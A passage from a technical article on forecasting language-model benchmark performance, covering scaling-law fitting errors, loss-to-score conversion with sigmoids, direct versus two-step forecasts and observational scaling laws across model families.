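The full law was clearly better on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks with by far the most questions. It was much worse on the two ARC sets of science questions, which gave the compute-only law the lower average error. Compute alone doesn't capture everything that affects the loss, but 16 runs may be too few to estimate five constants on a noisy task. Some of the fitted constants look implausible. For example, the floor for CommonsenseQA was 0.00, which would mean that a large enough model could predict every answer with certainty.

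The errors on the small runs gave little indication of how far the law would miss the target. They averaged between 0.2% and 1.2% depending on the task, even where the law missed the target by more than 10%.

### How the fitting procedure changes the answer

The best-known scaling law of this form had a fitting error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla team's data points from the colors of a published chart and refitted the formula.

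| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| New fit | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

The Chinchilla team averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it. This made the numbers so small that the search program stopped before it found the best constants. At Chinchilla's compute, the original fit implies about 70 training tokens per parameter, and the new one implies about 20. The new figure agrees with the team's other two methods and with Chinchilla as it was built. The original constants give a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla, and the new ones give 1.97.

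The stated uncertainty was also wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the original confidence interval for one exponent was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, while the team probably had fewer than 500. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 also inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The broader Chinchilla findings have held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that they hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters.

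Readers often can't check for such mistakes. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and only 19 provided analysis code. It also refitted three datasets, changing one choice at a time. Leaving out the largest models greatly changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, while estimating compute as 6ND made no visible difference. It also tested using the same learning rate for every model size instead of the best rate for each. One such rate produced the closest fit of all the options, so a close fit is no evidence that the small runs were well tuned.

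Even a correct search can leave the forecast uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published ladders, including Llama 3's, and looked for other constants that fitted the small runs at least as well as the standard procedure's result. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. Depending on the ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Loss changes slowly with compute, so the curves differ less in loss. In the first section's example, a factor of 14 in compute corresponds to a difference of about 0.09 in loss, which is still almost half of the improvement the example forecasts between the largest small run and the target.

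Part of that spread came from poor searches, since the standard fits' misfit was 2% to 180% above the minimum. A better search would not remove all of it. On synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible misfit still differed by a factor of 75 in compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei give an algorithm for computing the range of predictions from all near-best fits. A developer could report this range instead of a single curve.

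Forecasters also have to choose which formula to fit. The Chinchilla form adds the effects of model size and data separately, while Kaplan's earlier formula let them interact. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both and mostly extrapolates better. In its hardest test on one dataset, the new formula had about a sixth of the Chinchilla form's error when the small runs covered only an L-shaped part of the grid of model sizes and data amounts. When the runs covered the full grid, its error was only slightly lower than the Chinchilla form's.

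### Predicting one loss from another

A developer who has a good forecast of the loss on general text can convert it into a loss on something else. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that pairs of losses follow a shifted power law:

L₁ ≈ K (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the known loss, L₁ is the loss to predict, and E₀ and E₁ are their floors. The forecaster estimates the floors from separate scaling laws and then fits K and κ. The two losses can come from one model tested on two datasets, or from two models of the same size trained on equal amounts of different data.

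Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from web pages to pure code. The fitted curves extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run used to fit them. Eight runs on a new dataset gave substantially better predictions when combined with an existing scaling law for another dataset than when used alone.

The exponent κ determines how far progress on one dataset carries over to another. Suppose K is 1 and the loss on web text falls from 0.4 above its floor to 0.3 and then to 0.2. With κ = 2, the loss on the other dataset falls by 0.07 and then 0.05. With κ = 0.5, it falls by 0.08 and then 0.10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw diminishing returns when they trained models on web text and tested them on code, but they often saw increasing returns on benchmark questions.

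The relation between loss on general text and loss on tasks changes with the pretraining data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints while varying one feature of training at a time. Two models of about 420 million parameters, both using the Mamba architecture, had almost the same average loss on general text (3.61 and 3.63). But the model trained on C4, a broad collection of web pages, had an average task loss of 4.75, compared with 3.88 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. Even removing duplicates from a dataset moved the curve slightly.

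Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference to the relation. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, affected it only slightly, as did replacing Mamba with the quite different Llama architecture. A developer can therefore improve the architecture and keep the same conversion from general loss to task loss, as long as the data stays the same, but would still need new small runs to refit the law that relates compute to general loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention one training method that does seem to change the conversion, which is to start with a shallow model and add layers during training.

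## Converting a predicted loss into a benchmark score

Once a developer has predicted the target model's loss, the second step is to estimate what score a model with that loss would get. The usual conversion curve is a sigmoid, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L is the loss and Acc(L) is the accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, b is the score from guessing, and a + b is the highest score the curve can reach. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b, and k sets the steepness. In this form, k is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises.

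Take an invented test with four options per question, where a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −8 and L₀ = 0.8.

| Loss | Accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 3% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 26.3% | 26.0% |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 58.9% |
| 0.70 | 76.7% | 74.0% |
| 0.30 | 98.7% | 98.6% |

If the target model's true loss is 0.70 and the forecast loss is 3% too high, the forecast score is about 74% instead of 77%, an error of almost 3 points. Near either end of the curve, the same relative error would hardly change the score.

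Benchmarks differ a lot in how steeply accuracy falls as task loss rises. In the curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for OLMo 2, raising the task loss by 0.01 bits per byte lowers accuracy by up to 2.3 points on HellaSwag, 0.9 on MMLU and 0.5 on CommonsenseQA. A forecaster therefore needs a much more precise loss prediction for HellaSwag than for CommonsenseQA.

The second step can use far more data than the first because it can include checkpoints from unfinished runs. These don't help to predict loss from compute, but Bhagia and colleagues found that they lay on roughly the same curve of accuracy against loss as finished runs. They therefore fitted each sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints from 16 small runs, after dropping the first tenth of every run and averaging neighboring checkpoints to reduce noise. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. This keeps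 the curve sensible for tasks on which small models do badly, but it means that the top of the curve is assumed.

### How accurate the OLMo 2 forecasts were

The table shows the errors for both OLMo 2 targets. The loss, conversion and full-forecast columns give relative errors for the 7B model. For the conversion column, Bhagia and colleagues put the model's actual loss into the sigmoid, which isolates the error of the second step.

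| Task | Questions | Loss | Conversion | Full forecast | 7B error (points) | 13B error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
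| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts came within about 2 points on the first four tasks. Across all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model.

The errors of the two steps can add up or cancel, so an accurate final forecast is weak evidence that both steps worked. On ARC-Challenge, the predicted loss was too high and the sigmoid gave too low a score even for the actual loss, so the full forecast had a larger error than either step alone. On Social IQa and PIQA, the errors partly canceled. The CommonsenseQA forecast was fairly accurate despite a large error in the predicted loss, because its sigmoid is so shallow.

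These averages leave out BoolQ and Winogrande, which Bhagia and colleagues excluded because their losses and scores were noisier. On Winogrande, the conversion alone had a relative error of 23.7%. They suggest identifying such tasks early by measuring how much the task loss varies over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of the small runs. Across ten tasks, the correlation between this variation and the conversion error for the 7B model was 0.82, but it drops to about 0.3 without Winogrande.

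The size of the small runs also matters. Cutting the ladder from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B model's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Bhagia and colleagues later used the same ladder, equal to 0.45% of the target model's compute, for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The errors were larger overall, but the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were still within 3 points.

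All these scores come from ranked classification, a test format in which the testing program measures the model's loss on the text of each option and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. Models generally can't do this until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder gave no useful data for it. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores in the letter format to within 0.4 points, but they had to fit the sigmoid to checkpoints from the first half of the 7B target run and the first quarter of the 13B target run. A developer therefore couldn't use this method to decide whether to start training.

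### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Accuracy, unlike task loss, also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects forecasts by tracing the calculation from likelihood to accuracy for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

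The calculation starts with the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. Exponentiating this gives the probability. The testing program divides that by the total probability of all the listed options to get the correct option's share, and marks the question right if that share is the largest.

Here is an invented question on which a larger model does worse.

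| | Correct option | Main wrong option | Each of the other two | Share of correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | Right |
| Larger model | 4% | 5% | 0.5% | 40% | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its task loss is lower. It still gets the question wrong, because the probability of one wrong option has grown faster. A model always answers correctly if it gives the correct option more than 50% of the probability. Below that, the result depends on how the rest is divided. For example, 40% is enough if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has the whole 60%.

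Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the score on each question correlated with training compute within a model family. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Using the probability itself gave the same result, because they compared ranks and the log preserves order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the proportion of questions to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

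The Brier score did not solve the problem, even though it changes gradually instead of jumping from wrong to right. It adds up the squared differences between the share of probability the model gives each option and the share a perfect answer would give, so it also depends on the wrong options. Its link with compute was no stronger than that of the correct option's share.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them can compete with the correct option. Gains on some questions therefore need not balance losses on others. The average probability of the wrong options doesn't help much either, since the result depends on particular options in particular questions. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together, but for a given probability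 of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they did not test whether such trends extrapolate.

The OLMo 2 results suggest that the problem is less serious for a large benchmark than for single questions. On MMLU, the conversion from actual task loss was off by only 0.3%, even though task loss ignores the wrong options. This may be because, among models that share the same data and architecture, the average probability given to wrong options changes steadily with task loss, so the fitted sigmoid already accounts for it. If the target model's data differed from that of the small runs, this relationship could change, and the sigmoid would then no longer fit.

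### Which loss to convert

Bhagia and colleagues compared three quantities that a forecaster could predict first and then convert into accuracy: general loss, measured on web text from C4; task loss; and a cross-entropy over the answer options, which falls when the correct option becomes more likely relative to the wrong ones. The table gives the errors of the full forecasts in percentage points, first for the 7B model and then for the 13B model.

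| Quantity predicted first | Average of eight tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loss | 2.0, 3.5 | 1.1, 2.6 | 3.7, 4.7 | 0.9, 2.5 |
| Task loss | 3.8, 4.2 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1.2, 2.1 | 10.4, 11.1 |
| Loss that counts wrong options | 5.1, 5.3 | 9.0, 10.4 | 5.9, 8.7 | 13.1, 12.3 |

General loss had the lowest average error, mostly because it did far better on the two ARC tasks. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as the default because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, whose results depend less on chance because they have many questions. Bhagia and colleagues also expect general loss to work less well for tasks that have little in common with web text.

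If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause of the problem, counting the wrong options should help. It did reduce the average relative error of the second step, the conversion to a score, from 3.6% to 2.75%. But a two-step forecast needs a quantity that is easy to predict as well as closely tied to the score, and the new quantity was harder to use because it varied so little. On PIQA, which has two options per question, it was 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one with 83% accuracy. For the 13B model, an error of 0.6% in predicting this quantity contributed to an error of 2.9% in the score.

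This may explain why *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* concludes that the choice of quantity hardly matters. The Apple team compared several losses and probability scores, and nearly all of them tracked accuracy closely. But the team tested only the conversion from measured values. In the OLMo 2 tests, the choice mattered much more when the forecaster also had to predict the quantity.

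*Averages over many tasks.* Gadre and colleagues also used general loss, but they predicted the average error rate (the share of wrong answers) over 17 tasks. Their curve is

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where ε is the error rate that very poor models approach, and k and γ are constants to fit. They chose tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points. For the conversion, they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters to the five small runs they had used to predict loss. Together, the six runs took about a twentieth of the compute of the target, which had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens.

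The relative error was 0.05% for a target trained on the RedPajama dataset, and 0.14% and 2.9% for targets trained on two other datasets. The 0.05% figure partly reflects luck. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the relative error for the RedPajama target rose to 10.6%. Predicting scores therefore required small runs that used more compute than those needed to predict loss.

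Single tasks were much less predictable. Relative errors on four of them ranged from 1.9% to 82%, depending on the task and the dataset. If the true error rate were 30%, a relative error of 82% would be about 25 percentage points. An average is easier to predict because forecasts too high on some tasks offset forecasts too low on others, but this doesn't help a developer who needs the score on one particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho found predictable scaling in only 39% of the cases they examined.

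Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, used a straight line to convert general loss into scores on individual benchmarks, in a method they call FLP. They trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters and predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion. They first fitted a power law of loss against compute. Then they fitted a straight line to accuracy against loss, using only checkpoints that scored at least 5 points above chance. A straight line can work because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight, but at low enough loss it would predict scores above 100%.

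On six benchmarks, including question answering and programming, the relative errors were within 5% for the 7B model and within 10% for the 13B model. The 7B model used only about 5 times as much compute as the largest small run, and the 13B model about 10 times as much. This is a much easier extrapolation than the one from the OLMo 2 ladder, and the small runs took much more compute. Together, the 12 small runs used about 22% as much compute as the 7B model and 12% as much as the 13B model. The 13B forecast may also have been less accurate because the ratio of tokens to parameters changed, from about 180 in the small runs and the 7B model to about 97 in the 13B model.

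A single general loss can be a poor predictor of benchmark scores when the training data changes. If a developer adds more code, the loss on code may fall while the loss on ordinary text rises, so the average may stay the same even though the model's abilities are quite different. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted separate losses for five kinds of text and used a small neural network to convert them into scores. For models trained on 0% to 50% code, most relative errors were within 10%, although those on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were 20% to 30%. When the data mixture stayed fixed, the separate losses moved together and the simpler one-loss method was more accurate.

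*Task loss at Meta.* *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes models with up to 405 billion parameters, the largest trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used scaling laws to choose that model's size and forecast its benchmark performance. For ARC-Challenge, it predicted the loss on the correct answers from training compute, then converted that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid. It also used forecasts from small models to compare mixtures of training data.

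Chen and colleagues found that Meta's procedure did worse than the straight line on their own models. They point out that Meta could fit its sigmoid to many checkpoints from the earlier Llama 2 models, while Chen's team had far fewer points. A sigmoid has four constants to fit instead of a straight line's two, so a forecaster with little data may do better with the line, provided the target stays within the straight part of the curve.

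### One step or two

The alternative is a direct forecast from training compute to score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* uses a law with only two constants for HumanEval and eleven other benchmarks:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, and C is the training compute. The correction subtracts the chance score from the accuracy and divides the result by the difference between 100% and the chance score, so guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1. The resulting curve is S-shaped, even though the formula is a simple power law.

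Suppose small models score 40% on a four-option test when trained with 10^20 FLOP and 55% with 10^21. Corrected for guessing, these accuracies are 0.15/0.75 = 0.20 and 0.30/0.75 = 0.40, and their negative natural logs are 1.61 and 0.92. Each tenfold increase in compute thus multiplies the negative log by 0.57, so at 10^22 FLOP it should be about 0.52. That corresponds to a corrected accuracy of 0.59 and a forecast score of about 70%.

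The Apple team fitted the law to models that were trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and scored at least 5 points above chance. The team then used the law to predict the scores of models trained with more compute. The errors averaged 2.0 points over the twelve benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A more flexible formula with a bend in the curve had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points.

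In the team's comparison, direct forecasts with the simple law were off by 1.5 points on average. Two-step forecasts were off by 4.4 points with a straight-line conversion and 4.7 with a sigmoid. The Apple paper attributes the difference to errors in the predicted loss that grow during the conversion, as in the example at the start of this section.

Bhagia and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They put the formula for loss inside the sigmoid and fitted the whole expression at once, predicting accuracy directly from model size and training tokens. This direct forecast had an average error of more than 30 points for both targets, compared with about 4 for their two-step forecasts. But it was worse on only four of the eight tasks, so a few failed fits must account for most of that average. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the fitted accuracy did not depend on model size.

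Chen and colleagues also found direct forecasts less accurate. They tried one power law for the score and another for its log. The second, which is similar to Apple's law, was especially unstable on HumanEval and TriviaQA.

The three tests differ in several ways that affect the result.

| | Apple | Bhagia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models available | 130 runs in all, including targets | 16 small runs | 12 small runs |
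| Constants in the direct law | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 20 to 200; targets 380 and 570 | About 180; 13B target about 97 |
| Target's compute relative to largest small run | Up to 6.7 times | About 80 and 200 times | About 5 and 10 times |

The number of usable runs probably matters most. A direct forecast, like a loss forecast, needs finished runs, so Bhagia and colleagues had 16 points to fit the seven constants in their direct forecast, but about 1,400 to fit the sigmoid in their two-step forecast. Chen and colleagues report that models needed more than 5 × 10^20 FLOP to beat chance on most of their benchmarks, which left only about three finished small runs for a direct fit. Apple had many more runs and only two constants to estimate.

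Apple's main test also kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, so compute alone determined both model size and data. The ratio varied widely in the OLMo 2 ladder, and the direct formula had to separate the two effects. Apple tested a version of its law that does this too:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This version has four constants. Its average error on held-out models was 1.8 points, and its average relative error was 6.4%. The held-out models included those with the largest compute budgets and all those with 160 tokens per parameter. A direct forecast can therefore still work when the ratio of tokens to parameters varies, if the forecaster has enough runs and a simple enough formula.

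Two-step forecasts had similar errors in both tests, 4.7 points in Apple's and about 4 in Bhagia and colleagues', even though the OLMo 2 forecasts extrapolated much further. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differed, but it suggests that the dispute is mainly about when direct forecasts work. A developer has good reason to try Apple's law with dozens of finished small runs that score above chance and were trained at the target's ratio. With only a dozen or so runs, a two-step forecast is safer because it can also use their checkpoints.

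Apple's results don't show whether its law would remain accurate for a target with 100 times the compute of the largest small run. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance directly across a 1,000-fold difference in compute, but it first sorted the problems by difficulty. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* recommends dividing benchmarks by difficulty to learn when their scores should be predictable, but its own forecasts use a single curve for each benchmark.

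## Forecasting from models that others have already trained

Developers often release families of models that differ in size but are trained with a similar recipe. A forecaster without a ladder could fit a curve to one family, but a family rarely has more than five models, which is too few for a reliable curve. Models from different families don't fit on one curve of score against compute, because their data and training methods differ too much.

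Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a way to combine model families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They assumed that all language models share a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. The forecaster can then produce an observational scaling law by fitting a benchmark score to the capabilities instead of to compute.

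### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method starts with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.

They then used principal component analysis to replace the eight columns with three. This technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. It works well when scores rise and fall together. The first of these components explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

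Within a family f, each component S rises roughly in a straight line with the log of training compute C:

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe the family's efficiency. The line fitted the first component closely in every family with comparable compute figures (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). It fitted the other two components less well.

A sigmoid then connects the components to the accuracy Y on the target task:

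ln(Y/(1 − Y)) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The constants β and α have no family label, so the forecaster can fit them to all the models at once.

Finally, Ruan and colleagues converted the right-hand side into a more familiar unit, the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well. For GSM8K, with the model writing out its reasoning before it answers, their fitted law is

ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = 2.04 log₁₀(C_eq) − 5.53,

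where C_eq is the Llama-2-equivalent compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. They also wrote the same law as a weighted sum of a model's scores on the other seven benchmarks. Putting the scores of four models into that sum gives these results:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Predicted GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^22 | 16% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^23 | 51% |
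| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 60% |

BLOOM took more than twice as much compute to train as Qwen1.5 7B, but a Llama-2 model could match BLOOM with about a tenth of the compute. A curve of score against raw compute would have to pass somewhere between BLOOM and Qwen1.5 7B.

### Tests on larger and later models

Ruan and colleagues fitted their laws to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and tested them on the 30 models above that limit. They compared the results with forecasts from training compute or model size alone.

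Ruan and colleagues first tried four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of unusual tests, that earlier researchers had labeled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. With so many models of different ability, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth sigmoids. The capability components predicted the larger models' scores accurately, and much better than compute alone did. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value, because too many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K from the standard benchmarks, since it tests arithmetic too. The method was less accurate on another task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, perhaps because none of the standard benchmarks measures anything similar.

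The second test examined chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with ordinary prompting and another to scores with chain-of-thought, so the gap between the curves is the predicted gain. Both curves extrapolated well to the larger models. The gain from chain-of-thought grew markedly with capability. The gain from self-consistency, which takes the most common of five sampled answers, showed a much weaker trend.

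These forecasts extrapolate less far than the difference in compute suggests, because some models used for fitting were more capable than some test models. Phi-2, which was used for fitting, scored 58% on MMLU with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, while BLOOM, a test model, scored 31% with 17 times as much. Ruan and colleagues also varied the compute limit used to split the models and, for the BIG-Bench tasks, tried splitting them by accuracy on the task itself. In seven of these eight comparisons on the BIG-Bench tasks, forecasts from the three components had much lower overall error than forecasts from compute.

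They registered their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model from the previous section. The BIG-Bench forecasts held up well. On GSM8K, the forecasts for ordinary prompting were somewhat off but followed the general trend and were still better than forecasts from compute. The method also gave reasonable results on harder benchmarks that a public leaderboard had recently adopted, although Ruan and colleagues had to fit new curves for these. (Two further tests, on AgentBench and AgentBoard, concern agentic tasks.)

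A researcher can repeat this kind of analysis without all 47 models. A set of 12, chosen to cover the range of capabilities, reproduced the GSM8K trends. Randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 20 models.

### The missing efficiency of a new family

In all these tests, the forecaster already had the target model's scores on the standard benchmarks. For example, the registered formulas predicted Llama 3.1 405B's performance on word unscrambling from its scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and the other benchmarks. These forecasts help someone who wants to know whether a new prompting technique will keep working on stronger models, or how those models will score on a new benchmark. A developer deciding whether to train a model doesn't have those scores. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't carry over directly to pretraining decisions.

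To make a forecast before training, the developer would have to calculate the components from planned compute, which requires θ_f and ν_f. For a new family, these constants are unknown until some of its models have been trained and tested. Guessing them from other families gives a very wide range of forecasts. If a developer plans to use as much compute as Llama-2 70B did, the GSM8K law above gives a forecast of 81% if the new family is as efficient as Qwen1.5 7B, and 16% if it is only as efficient as BLOOM.

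Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues tried to narrow this gap in *Sloth* (2024). Their method also assumes a few underlying skills, but it predicts each skill from model size N and training tokens D:

skill = a_f + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N)(log D)

Only the starting level a_f is specific to each family. All families share the three slopes, so the forecaster can estimate them from public models and then needs to test only one model from the new family to estimate a_f. A second set of shared constants converts the skills into benchmark scores.

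For example, on a benchmark that depends on one skill and where guessing never gives a correct answer, the shared curve might predict 20% for a small model from an average family and 60% for a large one. If the new family's small model scores 30%, its log-odds, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), are 0.54 higher than average. Adding 0.54 to the large model's log-odds raises its forecast from 60% to 72%. If noise had lowered the small model's score to 27%, the forecast would have been 69%. A single model is therefore enough to set the family's level, but any error in its score carries over to the forecast.

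Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families. For each family tested, they used only the smallest model from that family and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, which included a compute-only law with one curve for all families and a version of Ruan's method that predicted the components from compute. Its errors were also similar to or lower than those of a version that fitted every benchmark separately, so assuming that a few skills underlie all 12 benchmarks did not make the predictions much worse.

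The fitted skills also depended on different inputs. The skill behind mathematics and science questions rose mainly with model size, while the one behind common-sense questions rose strongly with both size and data. A third skill, instruction following, depended heavily on instruction tuning, so Maia Polo and colleagues treated the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as two families with separate starting levels. This means a developer who tests only a small base model can't use its starting level to forecast the performance of a large model that will go through post-training.

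The method can also forecast scores on benchmarks outside the original 12. Maia Polo and colleagues left the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models out of the fit, predicted these models' skills, and converted those skills into HumanEval scores with a curve fitted to other models. The forecasts were fairly accurate. The researchers used a similar procedure to predict how often three held-out models would solve competition mathematics problems when allowed many attempts.

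Sloth lets a developer replace most of a ladder with public data and keep one small run. This relies on the assumption that the new family improves with scale at the same rate as the others. Ruan and colleagues let that rate differ between families. If it does differ, the error grows with the distance between the small run and the target model. One small run can't reveal this problem, but a second would provide a check. Maia Polo and colleagues say the main limitation is that Sloth needs at least one model from the family. They found that a version with a single starting level for all families worked well on some benchmarks, but not on all.

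Later work has kept the idea of shared capabilities. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) combines them with differences between model families. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that the best post-trained models reach at a given compute, rather than the average score. That estimate suits a developer who wants to know what a budget could achieve with good post-training, but the developer would still need a reason to expect a score close to it.

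*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on public checkpoints to extend a model's accuracy curve. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid law, and it also worked on model families it had not been trained on. But its input includes accuracies from earlier in the same run, so the method applies to runs already under way.

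### Whether a few dimensions still describe recent models

Ruan and colleagues' table predates the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which developers train to work through long chains of thought, often with reinforcement learning. Such training might have made abilities less correlated, for example by raising mathematics scores without improving anything else.

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the simplest version of the idea into practice, with one number per model. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, who fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

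score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(A − D))).

A is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Since all benchmarks share one scale, the formula can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and by mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

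Ho and colleagues found that one number predicted individual scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test of locating images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

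In principle, a developer who could forecast a model's index value could also predict its expected score on every benchmark. But small errors in the index can matter a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks. Between 145 and 150 index points, the expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 48% to 72% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI. The forecast is also likely to be too low for a very new benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that the fit probably overestimates such a benchmark's difficulty because few models have done well on it yet. Calculating the index requires no assumption about training compute, so the developer would still have to find out how efficiently its own recipe turns compute into index points.

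Other researchers have directly studied how many dimensions recent scores contain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models, at least 51 of which were reasoning models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also used data from Artificial Analysis.

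| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by first dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
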